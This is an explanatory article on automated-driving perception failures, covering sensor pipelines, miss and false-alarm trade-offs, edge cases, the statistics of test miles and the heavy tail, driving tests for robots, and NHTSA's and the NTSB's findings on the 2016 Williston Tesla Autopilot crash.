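# Edge-case perception failures in automated driving crashes

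## How an automated car perceives the road, and what an edge case is

Automated driving is the use of sensors and software to do some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating of a car. Two main forms are used on public roads. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls the speed while a person in the driver's seat supervises. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving within set limits and needs no human to take over. Both depend on a perception stack, the sensors and software that continually work out what objects are around the car and where they are going. Some crashes since 2016 have happened because the perception stack got this wrong, often in scenes that most human drivers would handle without much thought, such as a truck crossing a highway or a fire engine parked in a lane.

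### A cyclist at dusk

A cyclist rides out of a side street at dusk, some way ahead of a car traveling at 45 mph, or about 20 meters per second. Hard, steady braking at 7 meters per second squared would stop the car in about 3 seconds and 29 meters, so the software has to work out what it needs to know about the cyclist before she is that close.

*To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey of perception software, divides the usual system into sensing, perception, planning and control. Designs differ in how many steps they use (detection and classification are often combined), but the sequence below is typical.

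Detection starts with the sensors, which differ in what they measure. A camera captures color, shape and the text on signs, but distance must be inferred from its images, and at dusk it has less light to record. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. If a pulse reflected by a cyclist comes back after 400 nanoseconds, it has traveled 120 meters, so the cyclist is 60 meters away. Radar does the same with radio waves, and the change in frequency of the returning wave also gives the object's speed immediately. However, it measures only motion along the line between the car and the object, and a cyclist riding straight across the road has very little of it. Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so fading daylight affects them less than it affects cameras.

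*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the sensors on the 2018 Uber test car. Its one lidar had a range of just over 100 meters in all directions, which is five seconds of driving at 45 mph. Its eight radars switched between a narrow beam that reached 180 meters and a wide one that reached 65. The range of its eleven cameras depended on the size and visibility of the object. If none of these sensors detects the cyclist, no later step has any data on her.

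Sensor fusion combines data from the car's sensors. In "late" fusion, each sensor's software makes its own list of objects and another program combines the lists. If that program fails to match the camera's detection of a cyclist with the radar's, it may list the cyclist twice or discard both entries as unconfirmed. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a racing car that uses late fusion and also corrects for the delay between a measurement and its result. At 20 meters a second, a delay of a tenth of a second causes a two-meter error.

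Classification means labeling an object. The Uber software could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other," which meant unknown. Classifiers learn from examples, which limit what they can recognize. *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, describes a camera system in Tesla cars that relied on a large set of images of the rears of vehicles. Complex or unusual shapes could delay or prevent the label. A cyclist seen from the side, in poor light, with a cargo box on the front, poses the same sort of problem. These problems matter because later steps use the label to predict what the object will do next, which no sensor can measure.

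Tracking links detections over time, so that the cyclist in this frame and the cyclist in the last one count as one object with a speed and a history. A common tool is the Kalman filter, which runs in a loop. It uses the cyclist's last position and speed to predict where she will be a moment later, say 40 centimeters further on after a tenth of a second. The software picks out a new detection near that spot, and the filter estimates her position and speed as somewhere between the prediction and the measurement. Matching new detections to existing objects is the hard part on a busy street. If the cyclist passes behind a parked van and the link breaks, she reappears as a new object with no history, and the software cannot calculate her speed from lidar until it has at least two new positions.

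Path prediction extends the track a few seconds ahead. The Uber software did this by combining an object's history with a goal based on its label. An object labeled "vehicle" in a traffic lane was generally expected to continue along that lane. An object labeled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. A cyclist crossing the road would therefore be predicted to move along the lane if labeled "vehicle" and to stay still if labeled "other", and neither forecast takes her across the car's path. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded her history and started over. Most predictors now learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, but they still depend on the output of earlier steps. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), they typically treat the positions and histories from those steps as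 certain, although these contain errors.

The planner then chooses the car's path and speed based on the forecasts, and the control system turns that plan into steering and braking. If the cyclist's forecast path does not cross the car's, the planner maintains speed, which is correct given that forecast. By the time the forecast changes, the car may already have covered much of the 29 meters.

Errors build up as data passes from one module to the next. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on combining camera and lidar data, finds that systems built from separate modules have not yet shown a practical way to counteract this build-up while running fast enough to drive. Part of the problem is that modules often pass on only a position, a speed and a few other figures, without the context.

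One response is to remove the modules. "End-to-end" designs train a network to go from raw sensor data to a driving path. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a recent shift of research toward these designs, and Stratil and colleagues name Wayve and Nvidia among the companies adopting them. The drawback is that the system no longer produces an explicit list of objects. After a crash, an investigator with the logs of a modular system can see that the cyclist was labeled "other" at a certain moment, but an end-to-end system may have no such label to look up.

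### Missed hazards and false alarms

A car that braked for anything that might be a cyclist would often brake needlessly, because almost every moment of driving contains no emergency and even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose the software decides ten times a second whether to brake hard, and brakes wrongly once in a million decisions. That is 36,000 decisions an hour and a needless emergency stop about every 28 hours. If a real emergency occurs once in 1,000 hours, the car makes about 36 false stops for every justified one. These figures are invented, and successive decisions are not really independent, but the imbalance is real. Needless hard braking is also dangerous, since the car behind may not stop in time.

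Designers therefore filter out some detections. One method is to require two sensors to agree. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one cyclist in ten and each raise a false alarm in one empty scene in 100, independently. If the car brakes only when both report something, false alarms fall to one in 10,000 empty scenes, but the car misses 19 cyclists in 100. If it brakes when either reports something, it misses only one cyclist in 100, but false alarms rise to about two in 100 empty scenes. NHTSA found in 2017 that Tesla's emergency braking required agreement between radar and camera, and noted that Tesla and comparable carmakers had designed their classifiers to avoid false braking.

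Another method is to delay braking. When Uber's software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it did this because it was worried about false alarms. At 45 mph, a car travels 20 meters in that second.

US law now addresses both missed obstacles and needless braking. The federal standard for automatic emergency braking (a function that brakes without the driver when it calculates that a collision is imminent) requires cars to avoid hitting vehicles and pedestrian dummies in track tests. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) adds two tests in which the car must not brake needlessly. One uses a steel trench plate, which road crews lay over damaged pavement (eCFR, the online federal code). *New AEB rule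 will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (Automotive News, 2024) reported objections from carmakers including Honda, Nissan and Volkswagen that the high test speeds would lead to more mistaken braking. The carmakers had a commercial interest in an easier test, but their objection is fair. Better sensors and training can reduce both kinds of error, but for a system of a given quality, fewer misses mean more false alarms, so somebody has to choose the balance between them.

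### Who should catch the error

The driver's role depends on the level of automation. The usual scale, from 0 to 5, comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road and steps in whenever the system responds badly or not at all. According to the document, there are events a Level 2 system cannot recognize. NHTSA sums up the driver's role as "You Drive, You Monitor." Emergency braking alone does not count as driving automation on this scale because it acts only for a moment, and a car at any level may have it.

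At Level 4, an automated driving system drives and anyone in the car is a passenger. The system must handle its own errors and, when it cannot or should not continue, bring the car to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition. Remote staff may advise it. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to go on. At Level 3, the system drives but may ask a person to take over.

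None of these backups works well against a perception error that the system does not detect. If the software has missed a cyclist, nothing prompts it to sound a warning, stop or call for advice. At Level 4 there may be nobody to notice the error, and at Level 2 the driver has to notice, unprompted, that the car is not slowing down. People are bad at this. The essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* points out that researchers have known since about 1950 that even trained operators struggle to pay attention to boring tasks, and that people who supervise automation that performs well come to trust it too much and react more slowly when it fails.

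A company may put a safety driver in a test car that it intends to run without one. SAE International still counts such a system as Level 4, because the level depends on the design intent. In practice, the safety driver is there to catch the system's errors and has all the weaknesses of a Level 2 driver.

### Edge cases and related terms

*Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) defines an edge case as a novel or rare situation that needs specific design attention, though it found no agreed definition. "Rare" here still means often enough to be a problem for a full fleet. Electric scooters were an edge case when they first appeared on the streets. Some engineers use "edge case" only for one condition at an extreme, such as very low visibility. They use "corner case" for an unusual combination of ordinary conditions, such as moderate rain on a curved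 road in dense traffic when someone brakes suddenly. The literature often mixes the two terms, and "edge case" covers both here.

Rare scenes matter because a fleet drives enough miles to meet them regularly. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet a once-in-a-million-miles scene about once in 80 years, while a fleet that drives a million miles a week would meet it about once a week. A scene can be easy for a human driver and still be an edge case if the system's designers did not prepare the system for it.

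The long tail is the very large number of different rare situations, such as furniture on the road, a flock of birds or a falling scooter, that together make up a substantial share of the risk. Xu and colleagues tried to measure it by searching 6.4 million miles of driving logs for unusual scenes. Their software kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1 percent, and human reviewers cut that to 0.03 percent of the total, or roughly one mile in 3,000. The figure depends heavily on what counts as unusual. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which presents another collection of hard scenes, treats all night driving as long tail because 88 percent of the scenes behind its count came from daytime, even though night driving is common for human drivers.

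That leads to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those it later encounters. This happens, for example, when a system trained mostly on daytime pictures encounters the cyclist at dusk. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) distinguishes this case, where the whole picture looks different, from one where a familiar-looking picture contains a new kind of object.

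The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Level 3 and 4 systems have to enforce such limits themselves, while Level 2 systems can leave this to the driver. Edge cases can still occur inside the domain. For example, a domain of "city streets at all hours" includes the cyclist at dusk.

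A functional insufficiency is a gap in a system's specification, or a limit on its performance, that can cause a hazard even when every part works as designed. The term comes from ISO's international safety standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). ISO's 2021 draft gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because of gaps in its specification.

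The crash accounts that follow use "perception failure" broadly. In many of them, the sensors detected the object, but the software then mislabeled it, mispredicted its path or ignored it. According to the NTSB, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Each account therefore identifies the step that failed, as far as the evidence allows.

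## How many test miles would show that a car is safe, as calculated in 2016

Companies that test automated cars often point to the miles those cars have driven without a serious crash. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research institute RAND, calculated how many such miles it would take to show that a car is at least as safe as human drivers. It used the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then, without a death. But average human drivers would also cover that distance without a death about 98.6 percent of the time, so Google's record was almost no evidence of whether its cars were as safe as human drivers.

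### Miles without a death

The calculation starts with a car that has the same small chance, F, of a fatal failure in every mile. The chance of getting through one mile is 1 − F. The chance of getting through n miles is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times, which for a very small F is almost exactly e^(−F × n). A tester who wants 95 percent confidence has to drive far enough that a car no better than the yardstick would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record. With C for the confidence, that means e^(−F × n) = 1 − C, and solving for n gives:

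miles = −ln(1 − C) / F

For 95 percent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3. Dividing this by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles that the cars must drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the tester then has to rule out the possibility that a less safe car had only one death by luck.

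The 95 percent describes how often an unsafe car would pass the test, not the probability that this car is safe. That probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reworked the RAND figure to take this into account. Suppose a company's simulations and its checks of backup systems justify 90 percent confidence that its car is 100 times safer than human drivers. On the most pessimistic reading, the other 10 percent is the chance that the car is just slightly worse than human drivers. The odds in the car's favor are then 9 to 1 before the test. Confidence of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death. If the company starts with 10 percent confidence, the odds have to improve 171-fold,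 and the distance rises to 476 million miles. A company that overrates its simulations will therefore stop testing too early.

Deaths are also the hardest thing to count because they are so rare. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, suggested counting crashes instead. He argued that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, which keep many crashes from becoming fatal. By that measure, about a million miles would be enough. This works if automated cars have the same mix of minor and serious crashes as human drivers, which cannot be assumed. A car that never scrapes a bumper while parking could still fail to detect a pedestrian when driving at 45 mph, and its seat belts would not protect the pedestrian.

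### Measuring the rate, and beating human drivers

Driving without a death only shows that the death rate is probably below some limit. Estimating the rate takes much more driving, because enough deaths have to occur to measure it. Random counts vary by roughly their square root, so estimating the rate to within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence, takes (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

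Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers is harder still. Over 5 billion miles, a fleet that is 20 percent safer would cause about 43 deaths instead of 54. Chance can easily hide a difference of that size, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that the test would detect it only half the time. Raising the odds of detection to four in five takes 11 billion miles. For a fleet that is 5 percent safer, the same odds take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for their 100 cars.

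| What the tester wants to show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20 percent improvement, with an 80 percent chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

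The report's estimates in years are much less solid than its estimates in miles, because they assume a fleet of only 100 cars. A contributor to a thread on the same mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, questioned that assumption, noting that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Kalra (2016) had already made a similar point in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noting that 10,000 cars running around the clock would finish the failure-free miles in about six weeks. Fleets have since grown. Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles by 2020 and has driven far more since.

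But a company with 100,000 cars on public roads has already released them. If those cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, about 96 people would die while the company collected its 8.8 billion miles. Larger fleets therefore don't undermine the claim that test driving alone cannot show before release whether a car is safe. Kalra and Paddock, who made that claim, recommended simulation, tests of particular scenarios, and pilot programs with rules that change as evidence comes in.

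The human benchmark also changes over time. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became better at protecting people. The rate also varies with the road, the weather and the driver. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to the mailing-list thread, Philip Koopman (2025) points out that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison, for example by comparing their own low-risk driving with an average that includes high-risk driving. Koopman is an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years.

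### Three assumptions behind the miles

The RAND formula assumes that every mile carries the same probability of failure and that failures are independent of each other. The probability stays the same only if later miles resemble the tested ones and the software does not change.

Strigini (2025) concedes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that these conditions do not normally hold. Strigini, a reliability researcher in London who published a version of the argument with Bev Littlewood in 1993, still defends the calculation as a best case. If a company has driven too few miles even when every mile counts in full, it has certainly driven too few when some count for less. This reasoning seems right for a company whose only evidence is its mileage. A company with good evidence from other sources may need fewer miles, as in Zhao and colleagues' example.

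The calculation assumes that later miles resemble the tested ones. A death rate per mile is an average that depends on the mix of driving conditions. For example, a car might cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles in daylight and 10 on dark roads (the figures are invented). If 2 percent of its test miles are dark, its overall rate is about 0.7, well below the rate for human drivers. If its owners later do 30 percent of their driving in the dark, the rate rises to about 3.4, roughly three times the rate for human drivers, even though the car hasn't changed. A repeated test route, such as the one Uber's cars drove in Tempe, makes this problem worse because it adds miles without adding many new conditions.

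*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how much miles driven in old conditions should count in new ones. In a favorable example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The paper assumes that adverse scenes fall from 14 percent of the total to 9 percent, and that an assessor is 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones. The number is low partly because the method always takes the most pessimistic view that the assessor's stated beliefs allow. A less cautious method would give more credit, but the assessor would have to justify the extra beliefs behind it.

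**The calculation assumes that failures are independent.** Successive moments of driving are related, since a car that misjudges a scene will probably still misjudge it a tenth of a second later. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call the assumption "only approximate, at best" for a program that makes repeated safety decisions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that wrongly assuming independence had little effect on some reliability claims but made others dangerously optimistic. It also found that a system with no failures can sometimes deserve less confidence than one with a few. A possible explanation is that a perfect record may come from either a reliable car or a long series of near-identical tests, while a few failures at least show that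 the tests varied.

The bigger problem is that cars running the same software can fail together. When one human driver misreads a dead traffic light, others may well read it correctly, but a thousand robotaxis with the same software may all misread it on the same evening. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman worries that during a power outage many robotaxis would need help at once and there might not be enough remote staff to give it.

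Clustering like this weakens the evidence from a clean record even if the average rate stays the same. A fleet that drives 275 million miles a year at the human death rate would average about three deaths a year. If the deaths are independent, the chance of a year without any is 5 percent, which is where the RAND figure comes from. If the same deaths instead came in groups of ten, each caused by one shared failure, such a failure would happen about once in three years, and the chance of a year without deaths would be 74 percent. A tester would need ten times the miles to reach the original confidence. Groups of ten are an extreme assumption, but smaller groups would also increase the miles needed.

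The calculation assumes that the software stays the same, but developers update it constantly. Koopman notes that every update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate earlier experience. If the count restarted from zero each week, no company could ever finish. Most of the program usually survives an update, so some of the old miles should still count, but not all of them, because retraining a neural network to handle one scene can change how it handles others.

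Zhao and colleagues looked for a compromise. In their example, a company has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support its claim for the old version. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If it is 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million more. At 80 percent, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because the old version started with a strong case from design and verification, while the new one has only the belief that it is probably no worse. The same calculation applies when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city.

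### The heavy tail

Test driving also helps engineers find and fix faults. A company might therefore hope that test miles will make its car safe, even if it accepts that they cannot prove the car is safe. Koopman argues against this hope using the "heavy tail", another name for the long tail of rare situations.

Compare two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise, on average, once in 100,000 miles:

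- Car A has 10 types of hazard, and meets each type once per million miles.
- Car B has 1,000 types, and meets each type once per 100 million miles.

Both cars start with the same total risk. Suppose engineers permanently fix each type the first time a car encounters it, and each car's fleet drives 10 million miles. Car A's fleet would be expected to encounter any given type ten times. The chance of never encountering it is e^(−10), or about 0.005 percent, so practically all of Car A's risk is gone. Car B's fleet would be expected to encounter any given type 0.1 times. The chance of never encountering it is e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent, so Car B keeps about 90 percent of its risk.

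Car B's engineers will have fixed about 95 faults, compared with 10 in Car A, but their car will still meet a dangerous surprise once every 110,000 miles or so, compared with once every 100,000 before the fixes. They would have to test for a billion miles to do as well as Car A.

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk, Koopman (2018) used larger numbers, assuming 100,000 types of surprise that each occur once in 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing would reveal about 1 percent of these types. Fixing that 1 percent would increase the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

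Nobody knows how many types of hazard there are, because nobody can count hazards that nobody has seen. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of his slides. His best reason for thinking that the number is large is that ordinary things combine in many ways. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. Pedestrians, poles and stop signs are all common in training data, but the right response depends on a small difference in how they fit together.

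The rate at which engineers find new types of surprise gives a company a clue about which car it has. If they fix each hazard when they first meet it, every later surprise is a new one, and the rate of new surprises equals the remaining risk. Car A's engineers would stop finding new types after a few million miles, while Car B's would still be finding them at nearly the original rate. This clue depends on the company noticing surprises that end harmlessly, as most do.

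The example also assumes that every fix works, which makes fixing hazards seem easier than it is. Koopman warns that retraining may fail to cure the problem, particularly in end-to-end systems, where engineers have no separate rule or module to correct. But the example also makes fixing seem too hard, because it assumes that a fix for one hazard helps with no other. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* makes this assumption explicitly, arguing that each rare problem differs in kind from the rest, so patching one leaves the others in place.

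This argument could be wrong if fixing one type of problem also helps with similar ones. A car that learns to avoid a mattress on the road will probably do better with a sofa. If each fix on Car B took care of ten related types, its 1,000 types would behave like 100 families, each met once per 10 million miles. After 10 million miles, Car B would keep about 37 percent of its risk instead of 90 percent, which is a large improvement but still far from Car A. Koopman accepts that generalizing helps. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of his position paper, recommends using road data to imagine whole classes of unusual situations. It adds that the car will also need some way to detect when it has met a surprise.

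Engineers can also fix hazards before anyone gets hurt. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe a strategy in which a company watches for unusual scenes and near misses and responds to each before a similar one causes harm. They add that the strategy must handle edge cases that occur together. A blackout could expose a fault and trigger it a hundred times in the same hour. Responding quickly matters more as a fleet grows, a point Matthew Squair (2018) made in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash* about companies moving from testing to production.

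The RAND statistics remain valid despite the heavy tail. If a car drives 275 million typical miles without a death, its fatality rate is probably low, however many rare hazards remain. But a tester cannot identify those hazards from a clean record, and so cannot tell which would become common in another city or season.

### Why a short driving test is enough for a person

The few miles a teenager drives with an examiner to get a license are too few to measure crash risk. At 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, an average driver would crash in about one of every 50,000 tests of 10 miles. A driver with 100 times that crash rate would still finish 99.8 percent of tests without a crash.

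Most licensing tests check eyesight, knowledge of the rules and physical driving skills, according to the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, which describes a proposal by the researchers Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle to license self-driving cars in a similar way. These tests leave out nearly everything that makes a scene unusual. Koopman explains in the essay *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020) that licensing also relies heavily on the applicant's age, because being 16 and human is taken as a sign of a general ability to cope with the unexpected. He points out that a 12-year-old who drives superbly and knows every rule still can't get a license, so the authorities clearly want more than skill in the test.

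Examiners can largely take three abilities for granted in a person, one of which is ordinary vision. Somebody who can read an eye chart can also recognize a man in a yellow raincoat. Koopman's team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had not included rain or roadworks. His 2018 talk shows other systems missing a cyclist, and a person standing next to a light pole. The designers of an eye test for such a system would have to think of all these cases and include them.

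Human drivers can also use common sense to handle situations that driving tests don't cover. An EE Times article reproduced by Design & Reuse gives the example of a mattress coming loose from the roof of the car ahead. A human driver sees what is about to happen and brakes or changes lanes. Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, gives a similar example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball (Tech Brew, 2026).

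The third is caution. People often notice when they don't understand a scene and slow down to gain time. Koopman considers machine-learning systems notoriously bad at this.

Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, almost all of them driven by people who have passed a driving test. The authorities therefore have an enormous record of how people who pass go on to drive. Because a new applicant comes from this familiar population, the examiner starts with what Zhao and colleagues would call strong prior confidence, and the test only has to catch the exceptions. There is no such record for a new driving program, so nobody knows how programs that pass the same test usually drive afterward.

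Koopman notes that very young drivers have historically had higher crash rates, and that nobody is likely to be a great driver without experience. People who have just passed the driving test are therefore among those whose judgment and caution are least reliable. The law partly accounts for this by typically withholding an unrestricted license until about age 18. A license has never been proof that a driver is safe. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, a study for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) describe it as a sufficient degree of assurance for its purpose, based on age, training and driving history as well as the road test.

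Still, higher crash rates among new drivers don't refute the argument. Even a new driver who was five times as likely as average to cause a death would cause one about every 18 million miles. The shared abilities don't make beginners good drivers, but they seem to keep most of them within a range of risk that society has measured and decided to tolerate. Unlike one beginner's mistakes, a fault in a program is also present in every car that runs it.

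Another objection is that people also fail in unfamiliar conditions. Drivers who have never seen ice brake too hard on it, and drivers in fog follow the car ahead too closely. Koopman grants that "Humans have edge cases too" and says that people usually muddle through, but he gives no figures for how often they do. People aren't dependably cautious on ordinary roads either. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes and distraction in 10 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that common sense makes people safe.

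The objection is a good argument against the idea that people handle everything, but it does less to weaken the case for the driving test. The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles comes from trillions of miles of driving, so it already includes deaths involving drunk drivers, ice, fog and whatever rare conditions people handle badly. A new program's record includes only the rare conditions it has happened to encounter.

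A driving test for cars is still useful, since a car that fails one clearly shouldn't be on the road. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan has proposed a basic competency test for automated cars. According to Fortune (2024), he points out that the United States relies on companies to certify themselves, while Europe and China already use outside testers. Sivak and Schoettle's idea of a graduated license, as CIO describes it, would let a car drive in good weather but not in snow until it had shown that it could. This addresses large differences between conditions that anyone can name in advance, but not unforeseen hazards such as a loose mattress.

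Others see a driving exam mainly as a way to win public confidence. *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar exams may build trust better than technical checklists do. That may be true, but it also calls for care, because people who watch a car pass a human test may assume it has the human abilities that the test takes for granted. Germany tried out such an exam in Berlin on June 11, 2026. *Germany just gave self-driving cars their first real exam* (Komarov, 2026) reports that a research vehicle from the Technical University of Munich drove a city route three times while three independent teams of inspectors scored it. The trial tested the scoring method. Three runs over one route can show whether inspectors agree about what they saw, but they provide very little evidence about how the car would perform on streets it has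 not driven.

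## Autopilot and trucks crossing the road, 2016 to 2019

Tesla released Autopilot, its driver assistance system, in October 2015. By the following summer, its customers had driven just over 130 million miles with it switched on, according to a company statement in CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016). One of them had died near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned across the highway in front of his Model S and the car did not brake. Less than three years later, a Model 3 hit another crossing truck in Delray Beach, also in Florida, in almost the same way.

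### Williston, May 7, 2016

At 4:36 on a clear Saturday afternoon, the Model S was heading east on US-27A, a four-lane rural highway with a wide median. A truck coming the other way turned left toward a side road and crossed the eastbound lanes without yielding. The car hit the right side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, which tore off the roof and killed the driver.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) uses data stored in the car to reconstruct its approach to the truck. The driver set the cruise control to 74 mph, nine above the speed limit, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact. The car recorded no further action by him, and neither he nor the car braked or steered away.

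The Tesla driver had enough time to stop. The road comes over a slight crest 1,132 feet before the intersection, a distance the car covered in 10.4 seconds, and NHTSA calculated that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds. At 74 mph, the car would travel about 230 meters in that time, and a driver who took a second and a half to react and then braked hard would have needed about 130 meters to stop. The truck was a hazard for only part of that time, since a witness driving behind it saw the Tesla come over the crest before the truck began to turn. But even that witness, who was probably a quarter of a mile back, thought the Tesla would have to slow down.

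### Why the trailer did not count as a target

NHTSA opened an investigation, PE16-007, in June 2016. In its closing report in January 2017, it explained why the car had not braked. The car had a forward-facing camera and a radar, and its emergency braking worked only if both detected a hazard. Neither was suited to detecting a trailer from the side.

The camera sent its images to a chip from the supplier Mobileye, which classified objects using a large set of pictures of the rears of vehicles. That is a sensible choice for preventing rear-end crashes, because a following car's camera records the back of the vehicle ahead. The side of a trailer instead appears as a long, high rectangle with a gap underneath, and according to NHTSA it would not have been a "true" target in Mobileye's dataset.

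Tesla's supplier had designed the radar for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. NHTSA does not explain the physics, but the reason is probably that a truck crossing at a right angle has almost no motion of its own toward or away from the radar, so the car approaches the trailer at the same speed as it would a road sign or a bridge. A car that braked for every such object would brake for overhead signs. The filtering that prevents this also matters in later crashes into stopped vehicles.

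The rule that both sensors must agree before the car brakes made this worse. A camera trained on pictures that don't show the sides of trailers will miss nearly every crossing trailer, and the rule then prevents braking whatever the radar reports. This differs from the earlier example of such a rule, in which each sensor missed objects at random.

The missing label may not be the whole explanation. According to the NTSB, the cruise control could also brake for an object that the camera detected but could not classify, if the radar also detected it. The stored data contained no sign that the car had registered the trailer even as an unknown object. The camera images investigators recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event, so nobody can check what the camera recorded in those last seconds.

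Other carmakers' systems had the same limitation as Tesla's. NHTSA tested a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a track, with the driver in control and with the assistance systems on. Both cars avoided most rear-end crashes with a stopped, slower or braking vehicle. Neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle that crossed their path or turned left in front of them. NHTSA then asked a dozen carmakers and several suppliers about their emergency braking. None had designed the systems in cars up to the 2016 model year to brake for crossing traffic.

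Engineers had known for years that automatic braking did not respond reliably to crossing traffic. Researchers on a project sponsored by NHTSA tried to develop tests for this situation and reported in 2011 that the target was "usually recognized very late or not at all." They doubted that carmakers could solve the problem soon, partly because more braking for crossing traffic could also mean more false alarms. Crossing traffic is common, and the NTSB cites research that attributes 36 percent of all US crashes to intersections. A crossing truck was an edge case for these systems only because engineers had built them around rear-end crashes.

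Tesla's statement gave another explanation, that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. This is partly plausible, because the sun was high and behind the car, so it would have lit the side of the trailer facing the car without shining into the camera. However, white paint and a bright sky make no difference to radar. If they were the main cause, a dark trailer on a dull day should have produced a different result, while NHTSA's explanation predicts the same failure in any light. The track tests support NHTSA's explanation, as does the Delray Beach crash, which happened before sunrise.

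### No defect, but a design that permitted inattention

NHTSA closed its investigation without finding a defect. The braking system had performed as designed, competitors' systems had the same limit, and Autopilot required the driver to watch the road. No part had failed, so this was a functional insufficiency, as defined earlier.

NHTSA also examined foreseeable misuse, because US law can treat a risk from it as a defect. It considered a distraction of more than seven seconds uncommon but foreseeable, and ordered Tesla to explain what kinds of misuse its engineers had planned for. The engineers had considered drivers who stopped paying attention or fell asleep. NHTSA accepted that Tesla's precautions, mainly warnings to keep hands on the wheel, dealt with any unreasonable risk.

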